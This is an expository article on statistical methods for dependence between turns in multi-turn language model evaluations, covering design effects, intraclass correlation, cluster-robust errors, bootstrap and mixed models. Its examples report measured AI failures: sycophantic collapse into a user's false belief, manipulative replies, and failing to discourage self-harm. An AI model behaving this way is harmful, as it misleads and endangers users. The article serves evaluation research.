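# Statistical methods for dependence between turns in multi-turn model evaluations

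## Why do the turns of a conversation depend on one another?

A multi-turn evaluation tests a language model by holding conversations with it and scoring its replies. Evaluators use these tests to study behaviour that a single question seldom reveals. For example, a model may give the right answer at first and abandon it after the fifth objection, or refuse a dangerous request and then fulfil it piece by piece. A conversation is a sequence of turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply, and each reply depends on the text that came before.

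Most textbook formulas assume that scores are independent, meaning that knowing one score does not help predict another. Turns in the same conversation break this assumption because a model that has just given in to a user is often more likely than usual to give in again. This is partly because its concession is now in the text it is continuing, and partly because the conversation may be one in which it would have given in anyway. An analyst who treats 2,000 turns as 2,000 independent observations will usually report more certainty than the data support.

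### What the data look like

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical example. Its benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Each scenario opens with a question that implies a false belief or a stereotype. A second language model plays the user, keeping to the mistaken view and writing a new one-sentence challenge after every reply. A judge, also a language model, scores each reply from 4 (the model firmly holds the correct position) down to 0 (it asserts the user's view as its own, which counts as a collapse). The conversation stops at the first collapse or after 25 turns.

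Data of this sort are nested. Turns sit inside conversations, and conversations sit inside scenarios, because an evaluator can run the same opening several times and get a different conversation each time. A few made-up rows, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable reply:

| Scenario | Conversation | Turn | What the user does | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning never strikes twice | 1 | 1 | asks a question | 0 |
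| Lightning never strikes twice | 1 | 2 | insists | 0 |
| Lightning never strikes twice | 1 | 3 | cites a relative's experience | 1 |
| Lightning never strikes twice | 2 | 1 | asks the same question | 0 |
| Lightning never strikes twice | 2 | 2 | cites a newspaper | 0 |
| Goldfish forget in seconds | 3 | 1 | asks a question | 1 |
| Goldfish forget in seconds | 3 | 2 | asks for more detail | 1 |

Turns can depend on one another even when the user's messages do not adapt to the tested model's replies. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) uses user messages written in advance, five turns for each of 500 openings. In its debate scenario, the user repeats one sentence of disagreement word for word. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat histories of 18 real people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots.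 For each user message, it gives the tested model the original transcript up to that point and scores the reply, but never includes that reply in a later turn. A failure by the tested model therefore cannot affect its next reply, but successive tests still share most of their text and come from the same person.

Some tools produce no turn-level scores. In Petri, an auditing tool in which one model interrogates another, the judge reads the finished transcript and gives the whole conversation a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the interrogating model can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. The resulting branches are not statistically independent, because they share the same beginning.

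### Which quantity to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, take the idea from clinical trials. They ask evaluators to settle what they measure, over which population, how they collect and handle the data, and how they combine the scores, all before choosing an analysis. With multi-turn data the last of these choices matters a great deal. Take three made-up conversations of five turns:

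- Conversation A: 0 0 0 0 0
- Conversation B: 0 1 1 1 1
- Conversation C: 0 0 1 0 0

| Estimand | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per turn | 5 failures in 15 turns | 33% |
| Share of conversations with any failure by turn 5 | B and C, out of 3 | 67% |
| Hazard at turn 3: the probability of a first failure at this turn, given none before | C fails; only A and C had no earlier failure | 50% |
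| Transition probability from failure to failure | 3 of the 4 turns that follow a failure | 75% |
| Effect of turn number | slope of a straight line through the failure rates at turns 1 to 5 | +7 percentage points per turn |

All five numbers are correct, but a report that gives only the 33% failure rate leaves out the 67% that a reader needs to know how often conversations go wrong at least once.

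Hong and colleagues report two further quantities from a single set of labels, the turn at which the model first abandons its stance and the number of times it changes sides. In the example, B changes sides once and C twice, although B fails at four turns and C at only one. B would rank as steadier by the number of changes because it stays wrong after changing sides.

The rule for ending a conversation also affects the estimates. If the evaluator had stopped each conversation at its first failure, as Tang and colleagues do, B would have contributed two turns and C three. The failure rate per turn would have been 2 in 10, or 20%, for the same model behaviour. The evaluator also could not have estimated the probability of a transition from failure to failure, because no turn would have followed a failure.

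Published results show that the share of collapsed conversations can keep rising while the hazard falls. In the false-belief scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25 of Tang and colleagues' 100 conversations by turn 5, 45 by turn 10, 53 by turn 15, 58 by turn 20 and 65 by turn 25. This running total can only go up. The hazard for each block of five turns is the number of new collapses divided by the number of conversations that had not collapsed before the block began. It was 25%, 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. The hazard was lower after turn 10 than before it, possibly because the most vulnerable scenarios had already collapsed.

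The uncertainty of a score also depends on which scenarios the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but the second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Most claims about a model's safety are about the wider population.

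### Where the dependence comes from

Carry-over is the effect of what happened at an earlier turn on a later turn of the same conversation. It arises because the model's reply depends on the full preceding text, the user's next message responds to that reply, and the next reply depends on both (Schessl, 2026, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*).

The best evidence that this matters comes from experiments that plant text in the history while keeping the question the same. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take sides on 56 controversial claims. With no history, the models departed from their usual side in under 5% of answers. They switched in 28% when the history showed the assistant taking the opposite side, and in 18% when it showed the user doing so. In three small open-weight models, accuracy on multiple-choice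 questions fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, also found drops of 10–20% across 11 models when failed attempts stayed in the context.

Carry-over is not universal, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running sum over many turns, and controlled the share of wrong answers in the history. For models that answered directly, accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in very large models. For Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, accuracy stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. An evaluator therefore has to measure carry-over for the model and task being tested.

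The length of the history can affect a model's responses even when no error has been planted in it. When Moore and colleagues added 350 more messages from the original chat before a test, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Turns can also depend on one another because of heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in risk between conversations that are present from the start. For example, one scenario may be harder than another, or one simulated user may happen on a more persuasive line of argument. Failures then cluster in certain conversations even if no reply influences the next. In Schessl's 202 conversations between people and chatbots, 40.3% of the variation in a label for manipulative replies was between conversations. Schessl calculated that turn-to-turn persistence of about the strength seen in that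 label would by itself produce a share of 3.5%. The gap is large, although the benchmark is illustrative and does not cleanly separate heterogeneity from persistence.

Heterogeneity and carry-over can produce similar patterns, and a study's design can make them even harder to tell apart. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) strung benchmark questions together into conversations. On one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a non-refusal. Some of that difference is probably carry-over, but the study ordered questions by similarity of meaning, so requests that deserved refusal tended to be next to each other. A later section describes methods for separating the two explanations.

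Separate conversations can also depend on one another. Two runs of the same scenario share its difficulty and topic. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) compares fifteen models on the same scripted conversation of 30 messages. The comparison is fair for that script, but testing more models on it would not show how much the results would change with another script. Turns from the same person also form a cluster, which is any group of observations that share something. In Schessl's corpus, one of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turns.

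The judge can also make scores depend on one another. Schessl's judge saw a summary of the whole conversation and its own labels for the five preceding rows, so some of the persistence in the labels may come from the labelling. Hong and colleagues had each reply judged separately, which avoids this problem. However, *FIGS* (2026) objects that a judge who labels replies one at a time can overlook a model that yields gradually and never openly switches sides.

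### Four quantities that the rest depends on

The running example is an evaluation of 200 conversations with 10 turns each (2,000 turns in all), in which the model fails on 10% of turns.

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value over many repetitions of the study. For scores of 0 and 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for independent observations, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of observations. With a rate of 10% over 2,000 turns, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/2,000) = 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 8.7% to 11.3%. This is a pooled analysis, which puts all turns in one table and treats each row as independent. If scores within a conversation resemble one another, the 10% estimate doesn't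 change, but the interval is too narrow. The 2,000 turns then provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent turns, called the effective sample size.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails at 10% of turns, and a tester sees three failures in three turns. If the claim is right and turns are independent, the probability of that result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which seems like strong evidence against the claim. But if the three turns come from one conversation, and a conversation that fails at one turn fails at every turn, the probability is 0.1, because a single failed conversation produces all three failures. The tester then has very little evidence against the claim.

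Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between a score at one turn and the same score at the turn before. Zero means no linear relation between neighbouring turns, and values near 1 mean strong persistence. In the sequence 0 0 0 1 1 1 0, where 1 marks a failure, there are six neighbouring pairs. The next turn fails in 2 of 3 cases after a failure and in 1 of 3 cases after an acceptable reply. The difference, 1/3, equals the lag-1 autocorrelation here because failures make up half of the earlier scores in the pairs and half of the later ones. The alternating sequence 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has a value of −1. In Schessl's corpus, the three sets of labels had median values of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16 within conversations. Computed within conversations, the measure misses lasting differences between them.

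The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures those differences as the share of a score's variance that lies between clusters rather than within them. Equivalently, it is the average correlation between two scores from the same cluster. In the running example, the clusters are conversations and the ICC is 0.3. This would happen if, for example, 27% of the conversations had a 37% risk of failure at every turn and the rest never failed. The overall failure rate would be 0.27 × 0.37 = 0.10. The variance between conversations would be 0.27 × 0.37² − 0.10² = 0.027, and the total variance of a 0/1 score with a mean of 0.10 is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the ICC would be 0.027/0.09 = 0.3. ICCs can be much higher for other kinds of clusters. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives values of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs of the same coding problem.

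The ICC also affects how many conversations contain a failure when 10% of turns fail. If turns were independent, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one failure. With the two groups just described, the figure is 27%. If the risk instead varies smoothly between conversations, following a beta distribution (a common model for probabilities) with the same average and ICC, the figure is 36%. The rate per turn and the ICC therefore do not determine the share of conversations with a failure, so an evaluator who wants that number has to count those conversations directly.

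## How much evidence is lost when turns are counted as independent?

In the running example, a model fails on 10% of 2,000 turns from 200 conversations, and a pooled analysis gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. If the ICC is 0.3, the correct standard error is 1.29 points, and the 2,000 turns provide as much information about the failure rate as about 541 independent turns.

### The design effect

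These figures follow from the rule for the variance of a sum, which equals the variances of its terms plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of terms. Take a conversation of m turns in which each score has variance σ² and any two scores have a correlation equal to the ICC. It contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its total is

mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

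If turns were independent, the variance of the total over a conversation's m turns would be mσ². Correlation between turns multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, which is called the design effect. If separate conversations are independent, their variances add, and the same factor applies to the whole evaluation. In the running example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is therefore 2,000/3.7 = 541, the standard error grows by a factor of √3.7 = 1.92, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 8.7–11.3% to 7.5–12.5%.

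The design effect is 1 when the ICC is 0, so no evidence is lost, and 10 when the ICC is 1, which gives an effective sample size of 200, one per conversation. If the ICC stayed at 0.3, making the conversations longer would help little. With 50 turns per conversation, the 10,000 turns would have an effective sample size of 637, and even with much longer conversations it would not exceed 200/0.3 = 667. Doubling the number of ten-turn conversations to 400 would raise the effective sample size to 1,081.

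Even a weak correlation within clusters can make default standard errors much too small when the clusters are large. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) cites a wage regression on 18,946 people in 49 groups defined by US state. The correlation within states was 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the design effect for a state-level variable was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the default ones. A chat log with a few conversations of several hundred turns each has much the same problem.

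Unequal conversation lengths reduce the effective sample size further. Cameron and Miller's version of the formula replaces m − 1 with the mean length minus 1, plus the variance of the lengths divided by their mean. Suppose half of the 200 conversations had 2 turns and half had 18. The total would still be 2,000 turns and the mean length 10, but the design effect would rise to 5.6 and the effective sample size would fall to 356.

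The design effect depends on cluster size, so a value from one evaluation doesn't apply to another with longer conversations. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives this dependence on cluster size as the reason for publishing ICCs, which researchers can use to calculate the design effect for their own studies.

### When the pooled standard error is too large

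Positive correlation can also make a pooled analysis understate its precision. Suppose the evaluator tests whether the model fails more often in turns 6–10 than in turns 1–5. Each half contains 1,000 turns, and the pooled standard error of the difference is √(0.09/1,000 + 0.09/1,000), or 1.34 percentage points. But every conversation contributes five turns to each half, so a conversation that is risky throughout raises both failure rates, and the excess cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is then 1 − ICC = 0.7 times the pooled value, and the correct standard error is 1.12 points. With an observed difference of 2.4 points, the pooled analysis gives p = 0.07 and the correct one gives p = 0.03.

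Both cases come from one formula in Cameron and Miller, 1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρu, where ρu is the correlation of the scores within a conversation and ρx is the same correlation for the variable whose effect the analyst is estimating. If that variable stays fixed throughout a conversation, such as which of two models is replying, ρx is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary design effect. For early versus late turns, ρx is −1/(m − 1) and the formula gives 1 − ICC. If a simulated user picks its tactic at random at every turn, ρx is close to zero, so the pooled standard error for comparing tactics is about right.

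However, this cancellation requires all pairs of turns in a conversation to have the same correlation. If the dependence comes from carry-over, neighbouring turns resemble each other more than distant ones, so most of the correlation lies within each half and doesn't cancel. Suppose scores one turn apart have a correlation of 0.6, scores two turns apart 0.6², and so on. The average over all pairs in a ten-turn conversation is 0.25, close to the value in the running example, but the variance of the early–late difference is 1.98 times the pooled value, compared with 0.75 times when all pairs are equally correlated. An analyst who knows only the ICC therefore can't tell whether the pooled standard error for a trend is too large or too small. The safe approach is to calculate the difference within each conversation and estimate the standard error from the spread of those 200 differences.

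The same approach helps when two models face the same opening prompts. Suppose each model's failure rate has a standard error of 1.29 points. If the analyst treats the two sets of conversations as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.82 points. If the models tend to fail on the same openings, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failure rates, a paired comparison reduces it to 1.29 points. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and also clustering the standard errors when the questions come in groups.

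### Correlating two measurements that both persist

Many studies of conversations don't estimate a failure rate at all. They measure something at every turn, such as how far the topic has moved, and correlate it with a label for the same turn. If the measurement has lag-1 autocorrelation a and the label has lag-1 autocorrelation b, the effective sample size for the correlation over n turns is

n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

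Schessl takes this formula from time-series statistics, where it dates from 1935. The product ab appears because a correlation is essentially an average over turns, where each turn contributes the product of the two series' deviations from their means. If the series are unrelated to each other and each one's correlation with its own past fades geometrically, values h turns apart have a correlation of aʰ in one series and bʰ in the other, so the products have a correlation of (ab)ʰ. Summed over all distances in both directions, these correlations multiply the variance of the estimated correlation by 1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + …), which equals (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). If either a or b is zero, this factor is 1 and no evidence is lost, however large the other is.

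Schessl works through a hypothetical conversation of 200 turns in which the measurement has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, the label has one of 0.33, and the correlation between them is r = 0.15. The usual test statistic is t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) = 2.13, with p = 0.034. The product of the autocorrelations is 0.264, so the effective sample size is 200 × 0.736/1.264 = 116.5. Replacing n with that number gives t = 1.62 and p = 0.11, so the correlation is no longer significant at the 5% level.

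Schessl also gives a deliberately harsh version that sets b to 1, which reduces the effective sample size to 22 and raises p to about 0.50. This setting is a limiting case for positively autocorrelated measurements and does not realistically describe a label.

The formula uses only lag-1 values within conversations, so it misses correlations that arise when some conversations have both high measurements and many positive labels throughout.

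### Corrections that need no model of the conversation

Three standard corrections treat the conversation as the independent unit and make no assumption about how its turns depend on each other. The small example from earlier, with five turns per conversation, is enough to show the first two:

- Conversation A: 0 0 0 0 0
- Conversation B: 0 1 1 1 1
- Conversation C: 0 0 1 0 0

The failure rate is 5 in 15, or 33%, and the pooled standard error is 12.2 percentage points.

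The simplest correction is to average the scores in each conversation and analyse the averages. In this example, the averages are 0%, 80% and 20%. Their standard deviation is 41.6 points, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 24.0 points, about twice the pooled value. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls averaging a first choice when the goal is to summarise each session and the variation inside sessions is a nuisance. When clusters are of equal size, averaging is equivalent to the more elaborate multilevel models.

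When conversations differ in length, averaging their failure rates changes the estimand. If each conversation stops at its first failure, the failure rate per turn is 20%, but the average of the three conversations' rates (0%, 50% and 33%) is 28%, because short conversations now count as much as long ones. Both numbers are valid, but the analyst has to decide which one the study is meant to estimate.

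Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimate alone and change only its uncertainty. For a failure rate the steps are:

1. Subtract the overall rate from every score.
2. Add up these deviations within each conversation. In the example the sums are −1.67, 2.33 and −0.67.
3. Square the sums and add them together, which gives 8.67.
4. Divide by the square of the number of turns (225) and take the square root, which gives 19.6 points.

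Most software then multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. With three conversations, this raises the standard error to 24.0 points, the same value that averaging gave.

Step 2 captures the dependence. If deviations within a conversation are uncorrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the pooled standard error. If they share a sign, as in B, the sum is large and squaring makes it larger. One conversation's squared sum is a very poor estimate of that conversation's variance, but as Cameron and Miller explain, the errors average out over many clusters. The method therefore needs many conversations, however many turns each one has.

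Miller, whose paper introduced many evaluators to clustered standard errors, calculated them for Anthropic models on three question sets. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test where several questions share a passage. It was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, also a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Squaring this ratio gives the design effect, and subtracting 1 and then dividing by the cluster size minus 1 gives the ICC. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* applies this conversion to medical data. For MGSM the ICC is about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the running example isn't extreme, although MGSM's clusters are translations of a problem rather than turns of a conversation.

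The third correction is the conversation bootstrap. The analyst draws 200 conversations at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the data, keeping all the turns of each conversation in order. Drawing single turns would destroy the dependence that the confidence interval is supposed to reflect. The analyst then calculates the statistic, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. A major advantage is that the method works for almost any statistic, such as a correlation, a transition probability or the share of conversations with at least one failure.

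All three methods depend on the clusters being independent, and conversations often aren't. Suppose the 200 conversations are five runs each of 40 scenarios, and turns from different runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1. Each turn then has a correlation of 0.3 with the nine other turns in its conversation and 0.1 with the 40 turns in the other four runs. The design effect is 1 + 2.7 + 4 = 7.7, and the standard error is 1.86 points instead of 1.29. Clustering by scenario accounts for both correlations, because every conversation belongs to one scenario, but it leaves only 40 clusters.

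Analysts can also use random effects to estimate the differences between conversations explicitly. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that any such model requires stronger assumptions about the dependence, and that avoiding those assumptions is the main reason to use cluster-robust methods.

### What goes wrong with few or very unequal clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean anything from under 20 to under 50, even when the clusters are equal in size. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, say the "few clusters" problem can also occur with many clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can reject true hypotheses much too often or, less commonly, much too rarely.

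The reason is that step 1 measures deviations from an estimate that the clusters themselves determine. A cluster that supplies most of the data pulls the estimate towards its own average, which makes its deviations look small. In Schessl's corpus, for example, four users supply 79.1%, 10.1%, 6.3% and 4.4% of the turns. Suppose an analyst clusters by user, and the only source of uncertainty is that users differ in their underlying failure rates. The variance from the steps above, including the G/(G − 1) correction, would on average be about 13% of the true variance, and the standard error would be roughly a third of what it should be.

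The jackknife is a better estimator for such cases. It leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the result, and estimates the variance from the spread of the recalculated values. Leaving out the dominant user changes the result a lot, so the variance estimate reflects how much the result depends on that person. In the four-user example, the estimate would on average be within about 4% of the true variance. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations suggest that, of the three common estimators, the jackknife typically gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too cautious. But no estimator can make up for the lack of data. These four users provide as much information about users in general as 1.6 equally represented ones, and a variance estimate from a single sample of four could be far off in either direction.

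The ordinary cluster bootstrap also works poorly here, because 32% of resamples of four users would leave out the dominant user. The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps every cluster, imposes the hypothesis under test, and randomly flips the sign of all the deviations in a cluster together. Repeating this many times shows how large the test statistic gets by chance. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it as one of the methods to use in most regressions with clustered data. In later simulations, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) found that combining it with the jackknife can be much more reliable than older methods when clusters are few or vary a lot in size.

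For language model studies, Lin advises adding such corrections when there are fewer than roughly 20 clusters and treating results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. Lin also stresses that no single cutoff works everywhere, because reliability depends on the ICC, the type of outcome and the balance of cluster sizes.

### Schessl's corpus

How much evidence is lost depends on the data. The most detailed attempt to measure the loss in chatbot conversations is Schessl's analysis of 202 chats between four German-speaking users and ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o), DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The chats contain 11,639 turns and range from 5 to 507 turns, with a median of 35. A language model judge gave each turn three yes-or-no labels, for manipulative replies, for the user and model building up shared ideas together, and for redefining established terms. Schessl computed 66 measurements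 per turn, mostly from the text and its embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and ran 113 tests of whether a measurement correlates with a label.

The measurements varied widely in persistence, largely because of how Schessl constructed them. Running totals had an average lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.91, since each value contains all the earlier ones. For measures of change from one turn to the next, the autocorrelations were mostly close to zero, and some were negative.

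In pooled tests, 67 of 113 correlations were significant. Some would be expected by chance, so Schessl applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the expected share of false findings, and 65 remained. Schessl then required each correlation to pass two further tests, one using the two-series formula and the other the conversation bootstrap. Only 35 of the 65 passed both, a loss of 46.2%. Schessl's preferred method, which instead applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the corrected p-values, left 30.

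The entire loss came from the bootstrap, since all 65 would have passed under the two-series formula alone. One running total had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turns. The formula gave it 6,260 effective observations, more than enough for significance, but the bootstrap gave p = 0.059. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's own average from both series, the correlation fell to 0.024. Nearly all of the original correlation came from differences between conversations, which the formula ignores.

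When Schessl split the tests for the manipulation label at a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25, exactly half of the correlations failed in each group, so the more persistent measurements did not fail more often. Checking a measurement's autocorrelation therefore can't replace running the bootstrap.

Even when a correlation remains distinguishable from zero after accounting for dependence between turns, its confidence interval can widen substantially. Smoothing one measurement over time raised its correlation with the manipulation label from 0.048 to 0.093. The pooled 95% interval for the smoothed version was 0.074 to 0.111, while the conversation bootstrap gave 0.047 to 0.137. The correlation is probably real, but the pooled interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

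### What the simulations add

In the real corpus nobody knows which correlations are real. Schessl therefore simulated data sets with the same conversation lengths, in which measurement and label were unrelated. A valid test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of them. In one of the two sets of simulations, the pooled test gave these rates:

| Label's lag-1 autocorrelation | Measurement's: 0 | Measurement's: 0.5 | Measurement's: 0.9 |
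|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.35 | 5.0% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 15.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 23.8% | 57.8% |

The first row and first column stay near 5%, as the formula with the product ab predicts. The worst combination in the full grid reached 70.6%. Schessl's combined test never exceeded 6.2%. The bootstrap alone and an ordinary test with cluster-robust standard errors did about as well, reaching at most 6.3% and 6.4% respectively. The two-series formula alone reached 52.0%, partly because short conversations yield autocorrelation estimates that are too low. When the true autocorrelation was 0.9, the average estimate was 0.745.

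These simulations included persistence but no lasting differences between conversations and no clustering by user. They show that the bootstrap works with persistence in a data set of this size, but they don't test it with lasting differences, which seem to have mattered a lot in the real corpus.

The number of resamples also matters. With 2,000, the smallest p-value the bootstrap can produce is about 0.001, which is above the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds for the first and second discoveries among 113 tests. The procedure can therefore report either no discoveries or at least three. In 87 simulated studies with exactly one real association, it found that association once. Schessl later reran the corpus analysis with 19,999 resamples, which removes this restriction, and the number of discoveries went from 30 to 31.

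### Why the share lost is not a false-positive rate

The 46.2% is a rate of disagreement between two procedures, not the share of pooled findings that are false. The current version of Schessl's paper describes it this way. The first version, from April 2026, had a different title, which encouraged readers to treat the share as a rate of false findings by stating that 42% of turn-level findings "May Be Spurious".

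A correlation can fail the corrected test because it isn't real, or because it is real but there are too little data to confirm it. The second happened in one of Schessl's simulations, where the true correlation was 0.05 and the series were very persistent (0.9 and 0.97). The pooled test detected the correlation in 83.3% of data sets and the combined test in 28.2%, so about two-thirds of the pooled findings were lost even though all of them were real. With the same persistence, the pooled test also finds correlations in most data sets that contain none, so its higher detection rate doesn't make it the better test.

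Testing the surviving findings on new conversations is a better check. Schessl set aside 50 of the 202 conversations, 36 of which had not been used in earlier work. In the other 152, 35 correlations passed the corrected test and 21 passed only the pooled test. When Schessl repeated the corrected test on the 36 unseen conversations, 10 of the 35 correlations replicated (28.6%), compared with 2 of the 21 (9.5%). The first version of the paper had reported replication rates of 57% and 30%.

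This is weak evidence that the correction picks out more reliable findings. Only two correlations in the second group replicated, the 56 correlations use heavily overlapping data, and Schessl decided how to construct the data after seeing the first hold-out results. A failure to replicate is also weak evidence against a correlation, because 36 conversations give little statistical power. Of the 21 correlations that had passed only the pooled test, 18 kept the same sign.

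### How far the 46.2% generalises

The share lost depends on choices and circumstances particular to this corpus. One choice is how to treat measurements that have no proper value at the start of a conversation, such as a change from the previous turn. Schessl's main analysis treats them as missing. Keeping the placeholder values that the software filled in instead gives a loss of 36.1%.

One user also dominates the corpus. Schessl repeated the analysis leaving out one user at a time, with a slightly different version of the test that gives a loss of 47.8% on the full corpus. The loss ranged from 43.3% to 67.5%, and was highest without the dominant user. So the general finding that many pooled correlations fail doesn't depend on one person. Individual correlations often do, since eight of the 35 surviving correlations changed sign when Schessl left out one of the users.

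The surviving correlations are also weaker evidence about individual turns than they might appear. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from both series, only 6 of the 35 correlations kept at least two-thirds of their size, 19 kept less than half, and 2 changed sign. Most of them mainly reflect which conversations have more manipulation overall. They could help flag whole chats, but they are poor support for a claim that a measurement reveals which turn is manipulative. The bootstrap could not detect this problem because it changes the uncertainty of the pooled correlation but not the estimand.

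It also can't detect a pattern that recurs in every conversation. One of the 30 discoveries involved a measure calculated over the preceding twenty turns. The measure almost always rose while that window was filling up at the start of a chat, and manipulation labels happened to be rarer in those turns. The correlation was −0.127 over all turns and 0.008 once Schessl excluded the turns before the window was full.

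The losses were much smaller on public data. Schessl ran the same procedure with 12 standard measures, such as message length and sentiment, on three collections of conversations between people. Every correlation that passed the pooled test also passed the corrected one in DailyDialog (23 of 23) and MELD (11 of 11), as did 18 of 19 in Switchboard, a loss of 5.3%. Each collection has more than a thousand conversations, and the labels mark things like questions and emotions, which have little or no tendency to persist from one utterance to the next. Pooled and corrected tests mostly give the same results under those conditions.

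A fourth collection, AnnoMI, falls in between. It contains expert-labelled demonstrations of counselling sessions, and some of the labels persist, such as whether a client is talking about changing their behaviour. For 24 correlations, Schessl compared the interval from resampling single utterances with the interval from resampling whole videos. The interval from resampling videos was wider in 23 cases, by a median factor of 1.7 and at most 4.0. Of the 22 correlations whose intervals excluded zero when Schessl resampled utterances, 17 also had intervals that excluded zero when Schessl resampled videos.

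## What do mixed-effects and hierarchical models estimate?

A mixed-effects model, also called a hierarchical or multilevel model, estimates the differences between conversations. Cluster-robust standard errors and the bootstrap account for these differences without estimating them. The model combines fixed effects, which are the same for every conversation, with random effects, each of which is one cluster's deviation from the average, modelled as a draw from a distribution. It requires stronger assumptions than the other two methods, but it lets an evaluator estimate how much the risk varies between scenarios and between conversations.

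### Building the model one term at a time

A straight line through failure rates would eventually pass 0% or 100%, so the usual model for 0/1 scores works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A failure rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. For two language models, A and B, tested on the same scenarios, a fairly complete model is

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × turn + β₂ × model + s + c + d × turn

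Here "turn" is 0 at the first turn and "model" is 0 for A and 1 for B. The random effects are s for the scenario, c for the conversation, and d for how far the conversation's slope departs from the average slope. In lme4, a package for the statistics language R, the line is

```
glmer(fail ~ turn + model + (1 | scenario) + (1 + turn | conversation),
      family = binomial, data = d)
```

The Bayesian package brms uses the same formula, with `brm` in place of `glmer` and `bernoulli()` in place of `binomial`. Every conversation needs its own label. If the first run of each scenario is labeled "1", the software treats all those runs as one conversation.

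With a single coefficient β₁, each extra turn changes the log-odds by the same amount. If β₁ is 0.1, a conversation that starts with a 5% risk reaches 11% at turn 10. If the risk jumps once and then stays level, a straight line describes it badly, and the analyst can estimate a separate effect for each turn instead. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell AI-written discussions from human ones, fitted discussion length both ways. Without a turn term, comparing two models whose conversations differ in length would mix the effect of the model with the effect of later turns.

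The coefficient on turn number also reflects anything else that changes as the conversation proceeds. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 clinicians and trainees play five fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b and label 829 replies. The clients disclosed one more risk factor for suicide in each of the seven turns. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated probability that the model invited the user to keep talking was 5% at the first turn and 0.8% at the seventh. The decline was statistically significant, but the coefficient combines the effect of a longer conversation with the effect of more disclosed risk factors. The disclosures also came in only five different orders.

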